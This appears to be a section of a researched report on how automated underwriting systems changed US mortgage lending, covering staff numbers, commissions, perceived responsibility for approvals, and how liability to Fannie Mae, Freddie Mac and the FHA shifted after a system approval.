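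The savings on underwriters' pay were apparently small compared with the gains from extra volume. MindBox (2003), which supplied the software behind CLUES, quoted Countrywide's chairman, Angelo Mozilo, as saying that the system saved more than $5 million a year in underwriting costs. Countrywide was processing over 100,000 loans a month, so $5 million comes to only about $4 a loan. Its lending had more than doubled in two years, which Berry said would have been impossible without the technology.

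According to Berry, brokers needed no training beyond learning to use the site and understand the results. An underwriter had needed years to learn the job. The broker had to know what to enter and which documents to collect, but not why a loan passed. Closing the loan still took much longer than rating it. Foote and colleagues found that the average refinancing took about two months in the early 1990s, under 30 business days by the end of the decade and about 20 in 2005.

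Countrywide's system, like Fannie Mae's, required fewer documents from some borrowers. Berry explained that many documents were "not indicative of default". That may well have been true of Countrywide's past loans, but requiring a pay stub also discourages people from making up an income. If every past borrower had to supply one, Countrywide could not learn from its records how honest borrowers and brokers would be without that requirement.

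Berry also said that Countrywide was taking out "the X factor of subjectivity" by evaluating every transaction on the data. Countrywide did apply the same rules to every application, but the data came from the 100,000 originators, each of whom could decide how carefully to question a borrower about income or debts.

### More products than an officer could know

Countrywide was also working on a program to help originators choose a loan for each borrower. Berry thought they would need it because the range of products was so complex that no loan officer or originator "exactly understands every option available".

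Lenders had added many new kinds of mortgage during the boom. Prassas (2011), in *Employment in financial activities*, mentions 40-year mortgages and interest-only loans among them. The table shows what these could mean for someone borrowing $200,000 at a fixed rate of 6 percent, if the interest-only period lasts ten years and the borrower repays the loan over the following twenty:

| Loan | Monthly payment at first | Monthly payment after ten years |
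|---|---|---|
| 30-year | $1,199 | $1,199 |
| 40-year | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Interest-only for ten years | $1,000 | $1,433 |

The interest-only loan is the cheapest at first, but its payment later rises by 43 percent. It might suit a young doctor but be a serious mistake for someone about to retire. An officer has to understand the loan and know something about the customer's plans to tell these cases apart. This comparison covers only three products, all with fixed rates.

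Berry was promoting a program when he made this remark, and an officer can give good advice without knowing every product on the market. But an officer who sells ten kinds of loan may understand all ten and still be unable to tell whether an eleventh would have been better for the customer, and would have to trust the program that recommended it. Unlike approving loans, matching borrowers to loans had been part of most officers' expertise, and by Berry's account no officer could now do it completely.

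Levy and Murnane expected computers to make "complex communication" more valuable, meaning work that conveys a particular interpretation of information, as teachers, managers and salespeople do. Loan officers did a lot of it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2004 guide *Loan Counselors and Officers*, they often acted as salespeople, and mortgage loan officers cultivated real estate agents who might send them buyers. They also explained the types of loan and the credit terms to applicants. Levy and Murnane point out that a customer cannot tell from a salesperson's words alone whether the advice is honest, and this applied to a borrower hearing about an interest-only loan for the first time.

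### The predicted decline in jobs

Around 1995, a commentary in American Banker predicted that computers would gradually reduce what mortgage originators could earn. Computers would get pay records and bank statements directly from employers and banks, estimate the value of most houses from recent sales, and ask borrowers questions to find them a suitable loan. It called underwriting "a shrinking, not a disappearing, function", because people would still have to handle the story loans. Some customers would also insist on personal service, just as some bank customers preferred tellers.

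Employment grew instead, at least in the years for which the Bureau's figures are available. The table combines industry counts from Mortgage Daily and National Mortgage News' *Mortgage Jobs Declined 115K in '07* with figures from the Bureau's household survey. The survey figures come from FRED's *Employed full time* series for loan officers and the matching series for clerks.

| Workers | Earlier number | Later number | Change |
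|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at mortgage banks and brokers | 352,000 (December 2001) | 483,600 (December 2006) | +37% |
| Full-time loan officers and credit counselors, all lending | 304,000 (2000) | 387,000 (2005) | +27% |
| Full-time loan interviewers and clerks, all lending | 120,000 (2000) | 184,000 (2006) | +53% |

The growth in the number of clerks is the most surprising, because their work should have been the easiest to automate. They interviewed applicants, verified references and checked that loan papers were complete, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They worked on all kinds of loans, so mortgages may not explain the whole increase.

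These figures are consistent with Larkin's memory of layoffs. They start in 2000 or later, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were already buying more than half of their loans through automated systems, so they leave out any earlier losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counted underwriters as loan officers, according to the definition in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2006*, so a lender that replaced ten underwriters with ten salespeople would have had the same number of "loan officers" as before.

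The figures are consistent with the technology saving labor. The Bureau wrote in 2004 that credit scoring let loan officers, and underwriters in particular, evaluate many more loans in much less time. It expected this to offset part of the growth in demand for staff. But some loans still took a lot of work. In National Mortgage News' *Mortgage Hiring Spree Over*, Jay Brinkmann, an economist at the Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade group, described loans for buying a home as "labor-intensive". He expected such lending to stay high in 2006 and to protect some jobs as total volume fell.

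The commentary was partly right about money. Foote and colleagues report that the amount originators kept from each loan to cover costs and profit fell sharply during the 1990s. But loan officers made up for it with more loans and larger ones. Their median pay, across all types of lending, rose from $43,980 in 2002 to $51,760 in 2006, an 18 percent increase before inflation. Brinkmann likewise thought loan officers could do fairly well on fewer loans because the average loan had grown so much.

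When the boom ended, the jobs went quickly. Mortgage banks and brokers cut 114,600 workers in 2007, nearly a quarter of the total. Prassas, who measured from the peak in April 2006 to December 2007, puts the loss at about a third. Employment in these years followed the amount of lending much more closely than it followed the spread of the software, which lenders kept using after they had dismissed the staff. The prediction itself survived, and in 2016 Inside Mortgage Finance published an article called *Should Loan Officers Worry About Automation?*

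### Pay by commission

Most loan officers earned a commission, which encouraged them to make more loans, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau's 2004 guide describes the commission in one place as based on the number of loans and in another as based on their value. Employers probably used both methods. Some employers also paid a salary, and others paid only a salary.

Suppose a loan officer earns 0.5 percent of each loan that closes. The officer earns $1,000 on a $200,000 loan and nothing on an application that the lender turns down. If a default costs the owner of the loan $80,000, the expected loss is $1,600 on a $200,000 loan with a 2 percent chance of default and $16,000 on one with a 20 percent chance. The officer earns $1,000 on either loan. If the officer persuades the riskier borrower to take $240,000 instead, the officer earns another $200.

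An officer paid this kind of commission still had some reasons to care how loans turned out. Real estate agents might stop sending buyers to an officer whose customers got into trouble, and an employer could dismiss one whose loans kept failing. But these penalties were uncertain and came late. The officer usually received the commission within weeks or months of the application, while Fannie Mae's statisticians judged a mortgage by its first four years.

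Commissions predated automated underwriting. The loan counselors at the small lender that HUD's researchers visited also earned them, but an underwriter had to read and approve their files. A broker using Countrywide's website entered the figures personally and learned within 30 seconds whether the loan was likely to be approved and the commission paid.

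## Did loan officers come to see an approval as the system's decision?

American mortgage staff clearly relied on automated approvals and cited them to customers, colleagues and loan buyers. It is much harder to tell whether they also stopped seeing those approvals as their own decisions, because researchers gathered very little evidence while the software was new.

The most direct way to find out would have been to interview underwriters before and after their employer installed Desktop Underwriter, and ask them whose decision an approval was. Researchers could also have measured how long underwriters spent on files the system had accepted, or tested whether they noticed a recommendation that had deliberately been made wrong. Later testimony is less reliable, since someone who approved a loan that failed has a reason to remember the approval as the computer's decision.

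No study of this question seems to exist for American mortgage lenders in the 1990s. British researchers did some related fieldwork at the time. *The Changing Lending Role of Managers in the Financial Services Sector* (1992) drew on interviews with 36 managers at a bank and a building society, and *IT-enabled credit risk modernization* followed the introduction of a decision-support program in a large bank's corporate lending between 1993 and 1996. The main American evidence consists of one company's figures on how its staff used a program and the recollections of a few people in the industry. Later studies of other kinds of lending, mostly in other countries, help to interpret this evidence.

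### Three meanings of "the system decided"

Suppose a system rates a loan "accept", an underwriter signs it off, and a loan officer phones the customer to say that the system approved it. The officer's statement would be accurate if nobody at the lender could have changed the answer. With Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector, the statement was never strictly accurate, because a lender could still turn down a loan rated "accept", but it was close to accurate at any lender whose staff never did so.

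A loan officer who says the system made a decision may still believe that people at the lender made it. The officer may cite the system as an excuse, or because doing so helps to reassure a nervous buyer, soften a refusal or answer a colleague who thinks the loan is bad.

The officer may also sincerely believe that the system made the decision. In that case the officer has little felt responsibility, or sense that the decision was their own. The lender or its staff may still be accountable for the loan, even if no one there feels they chose it.

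### Agreement at General Electric

The best figures on behavior come from General Electric's mortgage insurance business, whose program GENIUS was designed to imitate the company's own underwriters. Many of those underwriters doubted at first that it could handle the subtleties of their work. Golibersuch and colleagues, who built it, report that reliance on its recommendations grew gradually over six to nine months. After two years, they described it as heavy.

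Underwriters approved 98 percent of the applications that GENIUS recommended for approval, and they agreed with 90 percent of its recommendations overall. The timing suggests that these figures don't measure deference. The 98 percent figure dates from the first month, when many underwriters were still skeptical, and the overall rate started at 90 percent and stayed there for two years while reliance on the program grew. Underwriters who distrusted GENIUS apparently agreed with it about as often as those who relied on it, which makes sense because the program copied their own judgment.

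Two underwriters can have the same agreement rate even if one concurs with the program and the other defers to it. Suppose each receives 100 recommendations to approve. The first reads every file in full, forms an opinion and approves 98. The second glances at the program's summary, stops at two files with something obviously wrong, and approves the other 98. GE could have told them apart by having underwriters write down an opinion before they saw the recommendation.

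GE's underwriters, by contrast, saw the program's recommendation first, so even careful ones started from its answer. GE's audit staff also calculated agreement rates every month, circulated the results to all the branches, and used them to identify where more training was needed. Underwriters who often disagreed with the program might therefore have attracted attention, and some may have agreed with it to avoid that.

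However, there are signs that the underwriters kept reading the applications. They asked the developers to show them certain facts about an application even when the program had rated that part of the file favorably. They would have had little use for those facts if they had left the decision to the program.

The time underwriters saved also suggests that they did not approve most files on GENIUS's recommendation alone. GE estimated that productivity had risen by 20 percent, which would cut a 30-minute review to about 25 minutes. Because GENIUS produced its recommendation in seconds, relying on it alone for most files would have saved far more time. But the 20 percent is an average, and underwriters may still have hurried through the clean files and spent as long as ever on the rest.

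Underwriters also overruled GENIUS to accept loans it had advised them to decline, and these loans had nearly four times the delinquency rate of those it had recommended for approval. This is good evidence that its recommendations separated riskier loans from safer ones, but it does not prove that the underwriters were wrong to accept the riskier ones. If 1 percent of the recommended loans became delinquent, for example, almost 4 percent of the others did, and an insurer might reasonably cover a group of loans if 96 percent of them are in good order. GE also could not compare these loans with the ones its underwriters declined, because it never insured those.

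Because underwriters can overrule the program, people might also see rejecting its recommendation as the underwriter's decision alone, but following it as a decision shared with the program.

### What an approval let people say

Richard Bitner, who had run a subprime lending company, wrote in HousingWire that before lenders had automated systems, a broker would send an application to the lender's representative for a preliminary answer, which could fall through weeks later. By 2004 most subprime lenders had some kind of system, and its approval gave the broker "something more tangible to tell his borrower and his Realtor". Bitner explained that an approval all but guaranteed the money, as long as the property value and the information on the application held up.

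A broker who said the system had approved the loan was therefore making a useful prediction of what the lender would do. Bitner's account shows why brokers valued the approval, but not whether it changed how responsible they felt for the borrower.

Bitner says more about the lenders. In one of his examples, a lender had provisionally approved a borrower with a credit score of 590 for a loan covering the full price of a house. Three weeks later the lender would order a new credit report, find that the score had fallen to 550, and refuse the loan. Bitner's underwriters used to turn down 10 to 15 percent of brokers' submissions because of such falls. Once lenders had automated systems, they could use the broker's original report instead and no longer saw the falls, although the borrowers were as risky as before.

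Most investors accepted a credit report for 60 days, but AssetWise, the underwriting system of the mortgage company GMAC-RFC, allowed 120. Many lenders that sold loans to GMAC-RFC ordered a fresh report after 60 days anyway, to check that nothing drastic had happened. If the score had dropped a lot, they could either refuse the loan and annoy the broker, or lend to someone who no longer qualified. Refusing would show brokers that the lender only sometimes honored its technology's decisions, and they could take their business elsewhere.

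These lenders did not believe that the system had made the decision for them, since they had checked its answer, found it out of date, and still had to choose whether to go ahead. When they did, they were treating the approval as a promise to the broker. Bitner had some reason to emphasize the technology, because he was writing during the subprime crisis and had been part of the industry he blamed. But by his own account, competition for brokers' business caused much of the damage.

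In *FICOs and AUS* (2007), a former underwriter who wrote under the name Tanta described originators using approvals to defend bad loans. When she reviewed loans for buyers and listed a terrible one as a problem, the originator would answer, "Yeah, but we got a DU approve on that one." She replied that the originator had given Desktop Underwriter (DU) a loan that was "over its head".

Tanta noted that Fannie Mae had designed Desktop Underwriter for loans it could buy, which then meant loans of up to $417,000. On a loan of roughly that size, a 20 percent down payment can offset a minor weakness elsewhere. On a $1 million loan, she explained, the same 20 percent might not meet the basic guidelines, and other strengths would have to make up for it. Desktop Underwriter did not account for this difference.

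Investors who bought these larger or more unusual loans tried to fix the problem by requiring each loan to meet their own list of rules as well as get approval from one of the two main systems. Tanta compared the result to the Borg, the half-human, half-machine creatures of *Star Trek*. This arrangement makes it easy to lose track of who is responsible for a loan, because the originator can cite the software's approval and the investor can cite its list, although neither may have judged whether the combination made sense.

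On low-documentation loans, both systems treated any income entered as income the lender could verify, even when they then required less proof of it. A borrower could therefore qualify for lighter checks by exaggerating his or her income. An originator who had typed in the false income could still say, truthfully but misleadingly, that the system had waived the documents.

Tanta personally believed that some originators deliberately sent unsuitable loans through the systems to get a "seal of approval", though she did not count the cases. If she was right, some of the originators who cited Desktop Underwriter most insistently knew that its approval meant little.

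### Getting the answer they wanted

*Memorandum for the Record* (Cunicelli, 2010) summarizes an interview that another former underwriter, Jeremy Burcham, gave to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the causes of the 2008 crisis for Congress. Burcham had worked at CitiMortgage and then at American Home Mortgage, where, he said, loan officers could "play with a loan" until its release. If Desktop Underwriter turned a loan down, the staff could withdraw it and submit it to Loan Prospector instead.

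CitiMortgage had a safeguard for resubmitted loans. A loan that started in Desktop Underwriter kept its "DU" label if someone submitted it again. American Home Mortgage had no such label. Its underwriters could not even search by Social Security number to see whether a borrower had applied before, although the sales staff could.

An officer who tries a second system after the first has refused a loan is treating approval as something to obtain. This seems to show neither respect for the computer's judgment nor a sense that the decision is the officer's own, since an officer who felt that way would have to ask whether the first refusal was right. Like a student who retakes a test until he passes, the officer may regard the approval as official and still know that it is weak evidence of the borrower's ability to repay.

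The sales staff at American Home Mortgage apparently treated human underwriters in the same way. According to Burcham, they could withdraw a loan that an underwriter had questioned and resubmit it under a new number, and the underwriters had too many loans to notice. Senior salespeople complained about the few loans he declined. The software alone therefore doesn't explain their attitude, since they wanted approvals and cared little whether these came from a person or a program.

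Cunicelli wrote a summary, not a transcript, and Burcham was one witness looking back several years. Burcham's account is useful for understanding what people could do with the systems, but it contains no direct evidence of whose decision they thought an approval was.

### "No human being looking at the credit report"

Some customers were sure the computer had decided. American Banker's *Loan Decision Process Called Too Automatic* describes Sabrina and Michael, a couple from Nassau County, New York, who had agreed to buy their first home for $240,000. Six months earlier, a lender had preapproved them for another house. Since then, entries on Sabrina's credit report had cut her score from 651 to 554. She said the entries were mistakes and that she had resolved most of them, but the bureaus could take up to 90 days to record the corrections. The couple had less than three weeks to find a mortgage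 or they would lose at least $8,000.

"There is no human being looking at the credit report," said Michael, a real estate agent who claimed to see the problem all the time. He added that the computer could not determine whether there was an excuse or a letter showing that the information was wrong.

Michael was right about the software but wrong about the official procedure. An underwriter was supposed to review any file the system had not accepted, and could consider the kind of letter he meant. The lenders they tried may have skipped that step, or an underwriter may have reviewed the file and been unwilling to overlook a score of 554. A customer could not tell which had happened, so Michael's complaint is better evidence of how the process felt to borrowers than of what lending staff believed.

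In reply, a spokesman for the credit bureau Trans Union pointed to its dispute procedure. Fair Isaac's spokesman said that its scoring model was robust enough to cope with inaccurate information. Fannie Mae said it encouraged borrowers to check their credit reports before they applied. None of them told the couple to take their evidence to an underwriter, the one person with the authority to act on it in time.

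### Protection from blame

Retired British bank managers have spoken more openly about losing lending decisions to credit scoring. *The computer says no* draws on 32 interviews, 25 of them with people who had managed bank branches. For these managers, the right to lend was a measure of status. One could lend £100,000 without asking anybody, while a competitor in the same town could lend only £30,000, and only if the loan passed a credit score. Managers who lent badly could lose the right to approve loans, which seriously damaged their careers.

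Credit scoring took away some of that authority. Managers could override the scores at first, but doing so became steadily harder. In return, a former manager at Midland Bank said, if a loan went into default, the branch was "protected because it was credit scored" and had passed at the time. When a subsidiary of the Bank of Scotland introduced scoring in the 1980s, it presented this protection to its staff as a major advantage. Its managers evidently expected employees to be glad to give up responsibility for how loans turned out.

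This is the clearest evidence that a score could shift blame inside a lender, but it does not show that managers stopped feeling responsible. A former Barclays manager remembered refusing personal loans that had passed the score because he knew the customers' histories and thought the debt would be too much for them. The bank told him off and said his reasons were not relevant. Following the score would have kept him safe, but he was worried about his customers as well as his own record.

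Another manager had learned on his first lending course that his duty of care to customers included refusing loans that were not in their interest. He came to feel that he was trying to protect customers and staff from the bank, until he was told that this wasn't his job. Both men still felt a responsibility that their employers no longer wanted them to act on.

The interviews have weaknesses, which *The computer says no* acknowledges. Most of the managers had volunteered through retirement magazines and were recalling events from decades earlier. People who resented the changes may have been more likely to come forward. The 1992 interviews give a less gloomy picture. *The Changing Lending Role of Managers in the Financial Services Sector* found that managers were becoming more important as their branches' business grew. However, scoring of business loans spread after that study.

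Banks also reduced the managers' authority by moving lending decisions from branches to staff at area offices. Most of the managers objected mainly to scores for business loans. They generally accepted scoring as a necessity for personal loans, which are closer to mortgages. American mortgage officers had less to lose, because most had never had the authority to approve a loan.

### Does a score make people stop thinking?

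People who treat a score as the decision would be expected to put less effort into deciding for themselves. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. A loan officer there visits the borrower and collects the information. A committee of that officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decides on the loan. If it can't decide, it refers the application to a regional manager or sends the officer out for more information.

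BancaMia was a good place to look for shirking because committee members earned a bonus on each loan whether they or the regional manager had approved it, so they could pass a difficult case to the manager without losing money. In eight branches, a research assistant randomly assigned each application to one of three groups as the committee began to discuss it. Depending on the group, the committee saw no score, saw the score at the start, or saw it only after making a provisional decision.

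| | No score | Score at the start | Score after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Average discussion | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Committee reached a decision | 89% | 93% | 95% |

Paravisini and Schoar found that committees spent 16 percent longer on applications with scores, after allowing for differences between the applications. The share of applications that committees left undecided fell by about 42 percent. The extra time went mainly to the applications that took longest anyway, as one would expect if committees were working harder on difficult cases.

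The group that saw the score late is the most informative, because merely expecting the score made these committees more decisive. About three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before they saw it, and they almost never changed their minds afterwards. They could have waited for the score and followed it, since they knew that it was coming and that they could change their provisional decision. The score also contained no new facts, because the bank calculated it from information the loan officer had already collected.

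Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why the scores led committee members to work harder. Members may have prepared more carefully because their colleagues would soon be able to compare their opinion with a number. They may also have worked harder because they felt safer making a decision that they could justify with the score if the borrower later defaulted. The experiment is strong evidence that a score need not make people disengage, but it doesn't show whether they felt less responsible for the result.

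Paravisini and Schoar also considered whether committees might follow the score and ignore what they knew about a borrower, because the number would be easier to defend. They found little sign of this. Compared with similar branches outside the trial, the share of loans that defaulted fell by 1.2 percentage points, although the statistical evidence was weak. The trial probably understates the effects on the committees, because the gap between applications with and without scores closed by the third month. Committees had probably learned to estimate the scores themselves.

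BancaMia's committees received a score and still had to decide what to do, while an American underwriter who saw an "accept" already had a conclusion. Paravisini and Schoar caution that their findings do not apply to technology that completely replaces a committee's judgment. They cite research by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, who found that loan officers distorted the information they entered when their pay depended on the number of loans and the score alone determined the outcome. A commissioned broker with access to an automated system worked under similar conditions.

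### When staff can overrule the system, and when they can't

Two studies of lending in Germany suggest that people's beliefs about who decides depend heavily on what the procedure lets them do. For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Strich, Mayer and Fiedler interviewed 39 loan consultants at a large banking group in 2019, along with managers and staff of the company that supplied its software. The bank used the system for personal loans of up to about $100,000. Consultants entered the customer's details, and within minutes the system approved or refused the loan and set the terms. They could not change the answer or see how the system had reached it, but they had to explain it to the customer with the help of a script.

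Consultants here believed that the system made the decision, and under the procedure it did. One who had made loan decisions before the system arrived said, "Now I feel more like a data entry assistant." Others, who had moved from the service desk and could work as consultants only because the software made the decisions, liked the arrangement. One of these said that, since the system took the decision, "you can't actually make mistakes". This consultant's sense of responsibility had shifted to explaining everything well and accompanying the customer through the process.

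Even at this bank, the software did not decide everything. After 2015, it learned from repayment records that recent arrivals in Germany were more likely to default. The supplier's management board had to approve length of residence as a criterion before the system could begin refusing customers who had lived there for less than six months. The consultant described the branch accurately but left out the people who had approved the rules.

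In *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues studied German consumer loans of up to about €1 million, where staff kept more power. They held a roundtable and interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The lenders' systems gave traffic-light recommendations. Green meant the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, red meant the adviser should reject it, and yellow sent the application to a risk analyst, who could decide largely independently. In special circumstances, staff could depart from a recommendation or bypass the system.

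The experts stressed that "people make the decisions," as one who worked in credit risk management put it. That expert explained that an analyst might have good reasons to approve a loan despite a poor rating, or to refuse one despite a good rating. Others described loans that a person had to assess. The system counted one man close to retirement as having no income, although he had accepted a severance payment that would easily support him until his pension began in ten months. Staff also handled a mortgage by hand for parents on parental leave, whose situation did not fit the usual categories.

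These examples show that staff really could overrule the system, but they are exceptions, remembered because they were unusual. The study does not measure how often staff overruled a green or red light. If a bank's analysts overrule the system on one application in a hundred, the bank can truthfully say that people are allowed to decide, even though the other 99 follow the system's recommendation.

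Most of the staff who discussed human expertise regarded it as central and superior, but some thought the system's recommendations were more objective. Züger and colleagues also found that even experts directly involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated the technology. Some called it artificial intelligence, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules. A person who thinks a simple set of rules can learn and weigh evidence may trust it too readily.

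Fear of blame could have the same effect. Züger and colleagues suggest that employees who expect serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from a recommendation. Such an employee might follow the system nearly every time while still believing that people should decide.

In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the European Court of Justice held that if a person takes part in a decision but "draws strongly" on a system's output, the decision can still count as fully automated. Under that test, an underwriter's signature on an accepted loan would not by itself make the decision a human one, even if the underwriter believed it was.

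## Who answered to the investor for a loan the system had approved?

When a mortgage failed, the company that had bought it could ask whether the lender had broken a promise in the sale contract. The contract determined what the lender was responsible for, whoever its staff believed had made the decision to approve the loan. Lenders had traditionally promised that the facts in the file were true and that the loan met the buyer's standards. By the end of 1996, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac no longer required lenders to guarantee the judgment of credit risk on loans that their own systems had approved, but lenders still answered for the information they had entered.

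### What a lender promised when it sold a loan

Lawyers call these promises representations and warranties. According to *Reps and Warranties* (Moreland-Gunn, Elmer and Curry, 1996), sellers of home loans commonly promised that they owned the loans, that the figures they had handed over were correct, and that mortgage insurance covered any loan above 80 percent of the home's value. They also promised that they had underwritten each loan generally in line with Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's standards, and many promised this even when selling to a different buyer.

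The lender's promise about underwriting covered the underwriter's judgment. Suppose an underwriter approved a household with a debt-to-income ratio of 38.5 percent, above the guideline of 36, because it had good savings. By selling the loan, the lender promised that the savings justified exceeding the guideline.

If the buyer found a breach, it could make the lender buy the loan back and take any loss on it. Before 2012, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had "significant discretion" to decide whether a loan had an underwriting defect and what the remedy should be, according to the *Representation and Warranty Framework* from FHFA, which now regulates both companies.

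Buyers wanted these promises because sellers knew more about the loans than they did. Moreland-Gunn and colleagues compare the problem to the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars. A seller knows a car's faults better than a buyer does, so a buyer without a guarantee assumes the worst and offers a low price. The buyer of a thousand mortgages gets a computer file of balances and payment records, which doesn't show how the lender chose its appraisers or whether anyone lied.

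The Resolution Trust Corporation, a federal agency that sold the assets of failed savings and loan associations, first tried to sell loans with very few promises. Buyers offered low prices and insisted on expensive reviews of the files. Financial advisers suggested that limiting the promises could cut the price of fairly clean home loans by 2 to 3 percent. In August 1990 the agency gave in and adopted the usual promises, which lasted for the life of the loan.

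Buyers often checked a file carefully only after the borrower had defaulted, so a lender could hear about a mistake years after it had sold the loan. Moreland-Gunn and colleagues warned that lenders almost never tracked these liabilities or set money aside for them.

Credit scores also gave buyers a new way to choose which loans to check. American Banker's *Q&A* with Michael Stamper of Freddie Mac reported that mortgage bankers had complained for about a year of more repurchase requests. Their trade group partly blamed the two companies' use of credit scoring to find riskier loans. An underwriter might approve a loan on judgment, and the buyer might later select it for review because of a low score.

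### What the system's approval changed

Freddie Mac, the buyer, used Loan Prospector to assess the risk before the lender made the loan. It would therefore have been hard for Freddie Mac to complain afterwards that a borrower its own model had accepted was a poor risk.

Feldman reported the waivers in 1996 but did not list the promises they covered. Later editions of the companies' guides for lenders are much more specific. The details may have changed since the 1990s, but the FHA divided responsibility in a similar way in 1998, which suggests the basic arrangement is old.

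The table summarizes the terms in Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2025).

| Subject of the promise | After an approval by Desktop Underwriter |
|---|---|
| The borrower's creditworthiness | Waived |
| The loan's eligibility for sale to Fannie Mae | Waived, with some exceptions |
| Complete and accurate data, with no fraud | Still applies, and the waiver depends on it |
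| Documents to verify the data | Still applies, and the waiver depends on it |
| The property's condition, value and marketability | Still applies, unless Fannie Mae grants separate relief |
| Everything else in the lender's contract | Still applies |

The waiver covers a loan only if Desktop Underwriter found it acceptable on both credit and eligibility. That result must come from the final submission, and the data must match the loan the borrower signed for. A lender that gets an early approval on unverified figures therefore has no protection until it has checked them and, if necessary, run the loan through the system again.

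Accuracy and verification are separate conditions of the waiver. Under the 2025 wording, if the system allowed a lender to confirm a job by telephone instead of collecting a document, the call would meet the verification condition, but the lender could still lose the waiver if the borrower had lied.

Freddie Mac's terms are similar. Homebuyer.com reproduces a recent edition of its rules in *Freddie Mac Guidelines*. A lender whose loan receives an "accept" can get relief from its promises about creditworthiness and "layering of risk", the combination of several risks in one loan. After a "caution", the lender makes the final judgment itself.

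A lender has little room to defend approving a loan that the system rated "caution." Freddie Mac treats that rating as a strong sign that the combined risk is too high, so the lender has to find strengths that the system did not consider. A large down payment or plentiful savings would not qualify, because the system has already counted them, but verified income that the lender left out of the submission could.

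A lender that follows an "accept" is protected if the model was wrong, while one that approves a loan after a "caution" is responsible for its own judgment. This gives lenders a financial reason to follow the system, even if their underwriters disagree with it.

Fannie Mae's rules also make it risky for a lender to disagree with an approval. Under its *Invalidation of Limited Waiver of Representations and Warranties* (2015), the waiver ends if the lender has grounds for a different decision and overrides the system's recommendation. This doesn't matter if the lender then rejects the borrower, since it has no loan to sell. But if it changes the terms and approves the loan on its own judgment, it has to answer for that judgment.

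### Whose name went on a government-insured loan

The FHA insured lenders against default, so a lender that made an FHA loan had to answer to the FHA as well as to any buyer of the loan. Lenders in the FHA's Direct Endorsement program underwrote these loans themselves. Until 1998, a qualified underwriter had to certify having personally reviewed the credit application and the appraisal.

HUD's *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (1998) let lenders rely on an "accept" from an approved system instead of having a person review the borrower's credit and ability to repay. The FHA decided what score was good enough. The lender remained responsible for the integrity of the data, following the eligibility rules, and any part of the borrower's credit or ability to repay that the system did not evaluate.

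HUD (1998) had already changed the approval form that March, giving lenders a choice of two statements:

- If the system had returned an "accept", a representative of the lender certified "the integrity of the data supplied by the lender", that an underwriter had reviewed any appraisal, and that the loan was eligible for insurance. No underwriter's identification number was necessary.
- If the system had returned a "refer" or "caution", or the lender had not used one, an underwriter certified that he or she had personally reviewed the file and "used due diligence in underwriting this mortgage". The underwriter's number went beside the signature.

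An officer of the lender also had to sign a general certificate elsewhere on the form, stating that the information had come directly from the borrower and that the proofs of employment and savings had not passed through anyone else's hands. The officer also declared that the loan met the legal requirements for income and credit "in the judgment of the undersigned". This older wording stayed on the form even though nobody at the lender had to judge the borrower's credit after an "accept".

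The only comment HUD received on the new rule came from an underwriter, who thought it would be prudent to have a qualified person sign off each loan, partly to make sure the information was sound. HUD made no change, replying in *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (2000) that the form already held the lender accountable for the data and that the lender could choose who signed it, including the underwriter.

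The FHA then replaced the two companies' formulas with its own, TOTAL (Technology Open To Approved Lenders). This scorecard evaluates the borrower's credit and capacity and runs inside systems such as Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector. From May 1, 2004, only loans that TOTAL had scored could qualify for reduced documentation and easier credit rules, according to HUD's letter to lenders, *FHA's TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard Deployment* (2004).

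According to the FHA's user guide of December 2004, underwriters normally entered a personal identification number on the forms, but for a loan that TOTAL had accepted, the lender instead entered a code for the scorecard, then "ZFHA". An underwriter still had to review the appraisal, and HUD's *FHA Loan Underwriting* (2008) shows that by 2008 the loan summary form asked for that person's number. The paperwork could thus identify the person who had reviewed the appraisal, while listing a computer code for the review of the borrower.

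Yet HUD's *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2003), the rule that introduced the scorecard, made lenders "solely responsible for the underwriting decision". It called TOTAL a tool, "not a substitute" for the lender's reasonable consideration of risk. But when TOTAL returned an "accept", the same rule excused underwriters from certifying that they had reviewed the credit application. It is unclear how a lender could be solely responsible for a decision that none of its underwriters had to review.

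Under the user guide, lenders had to change an "accept" to a "refer" if they discovered certain problems, such as a disputed account or a bankruptcy that had ended less than two years earlier. An underwriter then reviewed the application, and the lender became "accountable for the credit and ratio warranties". That wording implies that the lender did not have the same liability for loans that remained accepted. Similarly, according to a later Freddie Mac guide, FHA loans with an "accept" get relief from certain representations and warranties.

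The most plausible reading is that the lender alone decided whether to make the loan and had to follow the FHA's rules when deciding, but did not guarantee that TOTAL had predicted the risk correctly. HUD received no public comments on the 2003 rule, so nobody asked it to explain the apparent conflict.

After an "accept", the lender also had to resubmit the application if the borrower's income or savings fell, or if it discovered a change that would hurt the borrower's ability to repay. The FHA could score the loan again with its own copy of the formula and return the file if the result fell to a "refer".

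### One default, three outcomes

Suppose a lender lends $100,000 on a $125,000 house to the household with the 38.5 percent ratio, then sells the loan to Fannie Mae. The borrower later stops paying and still owes $98,000. House prices have fallen, and the foreclosure brings in $70,000 after costs, which leaves a loss of $28,000. The loan was for 80 percent of the home's value, so no mortgage insurer covers part of the loss.

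The household's monthly debt payments are $1,540 in every case. The table applies the terms of Fannie Mae's limited waiver and assumes the lender kept all its other promises.

| | An underwriter approves the loan | The system approves it on true data | The system approves it on a false income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income on the application | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Actual monthly income | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,800 |
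| Actual debt-to-income ratio | 38.5% | 38.5% | 55% |
| What Fannie Mae could dispute | Whether the savings justified the high ratio | Nothing about the credit judgment | The income and the approval that relied on it |
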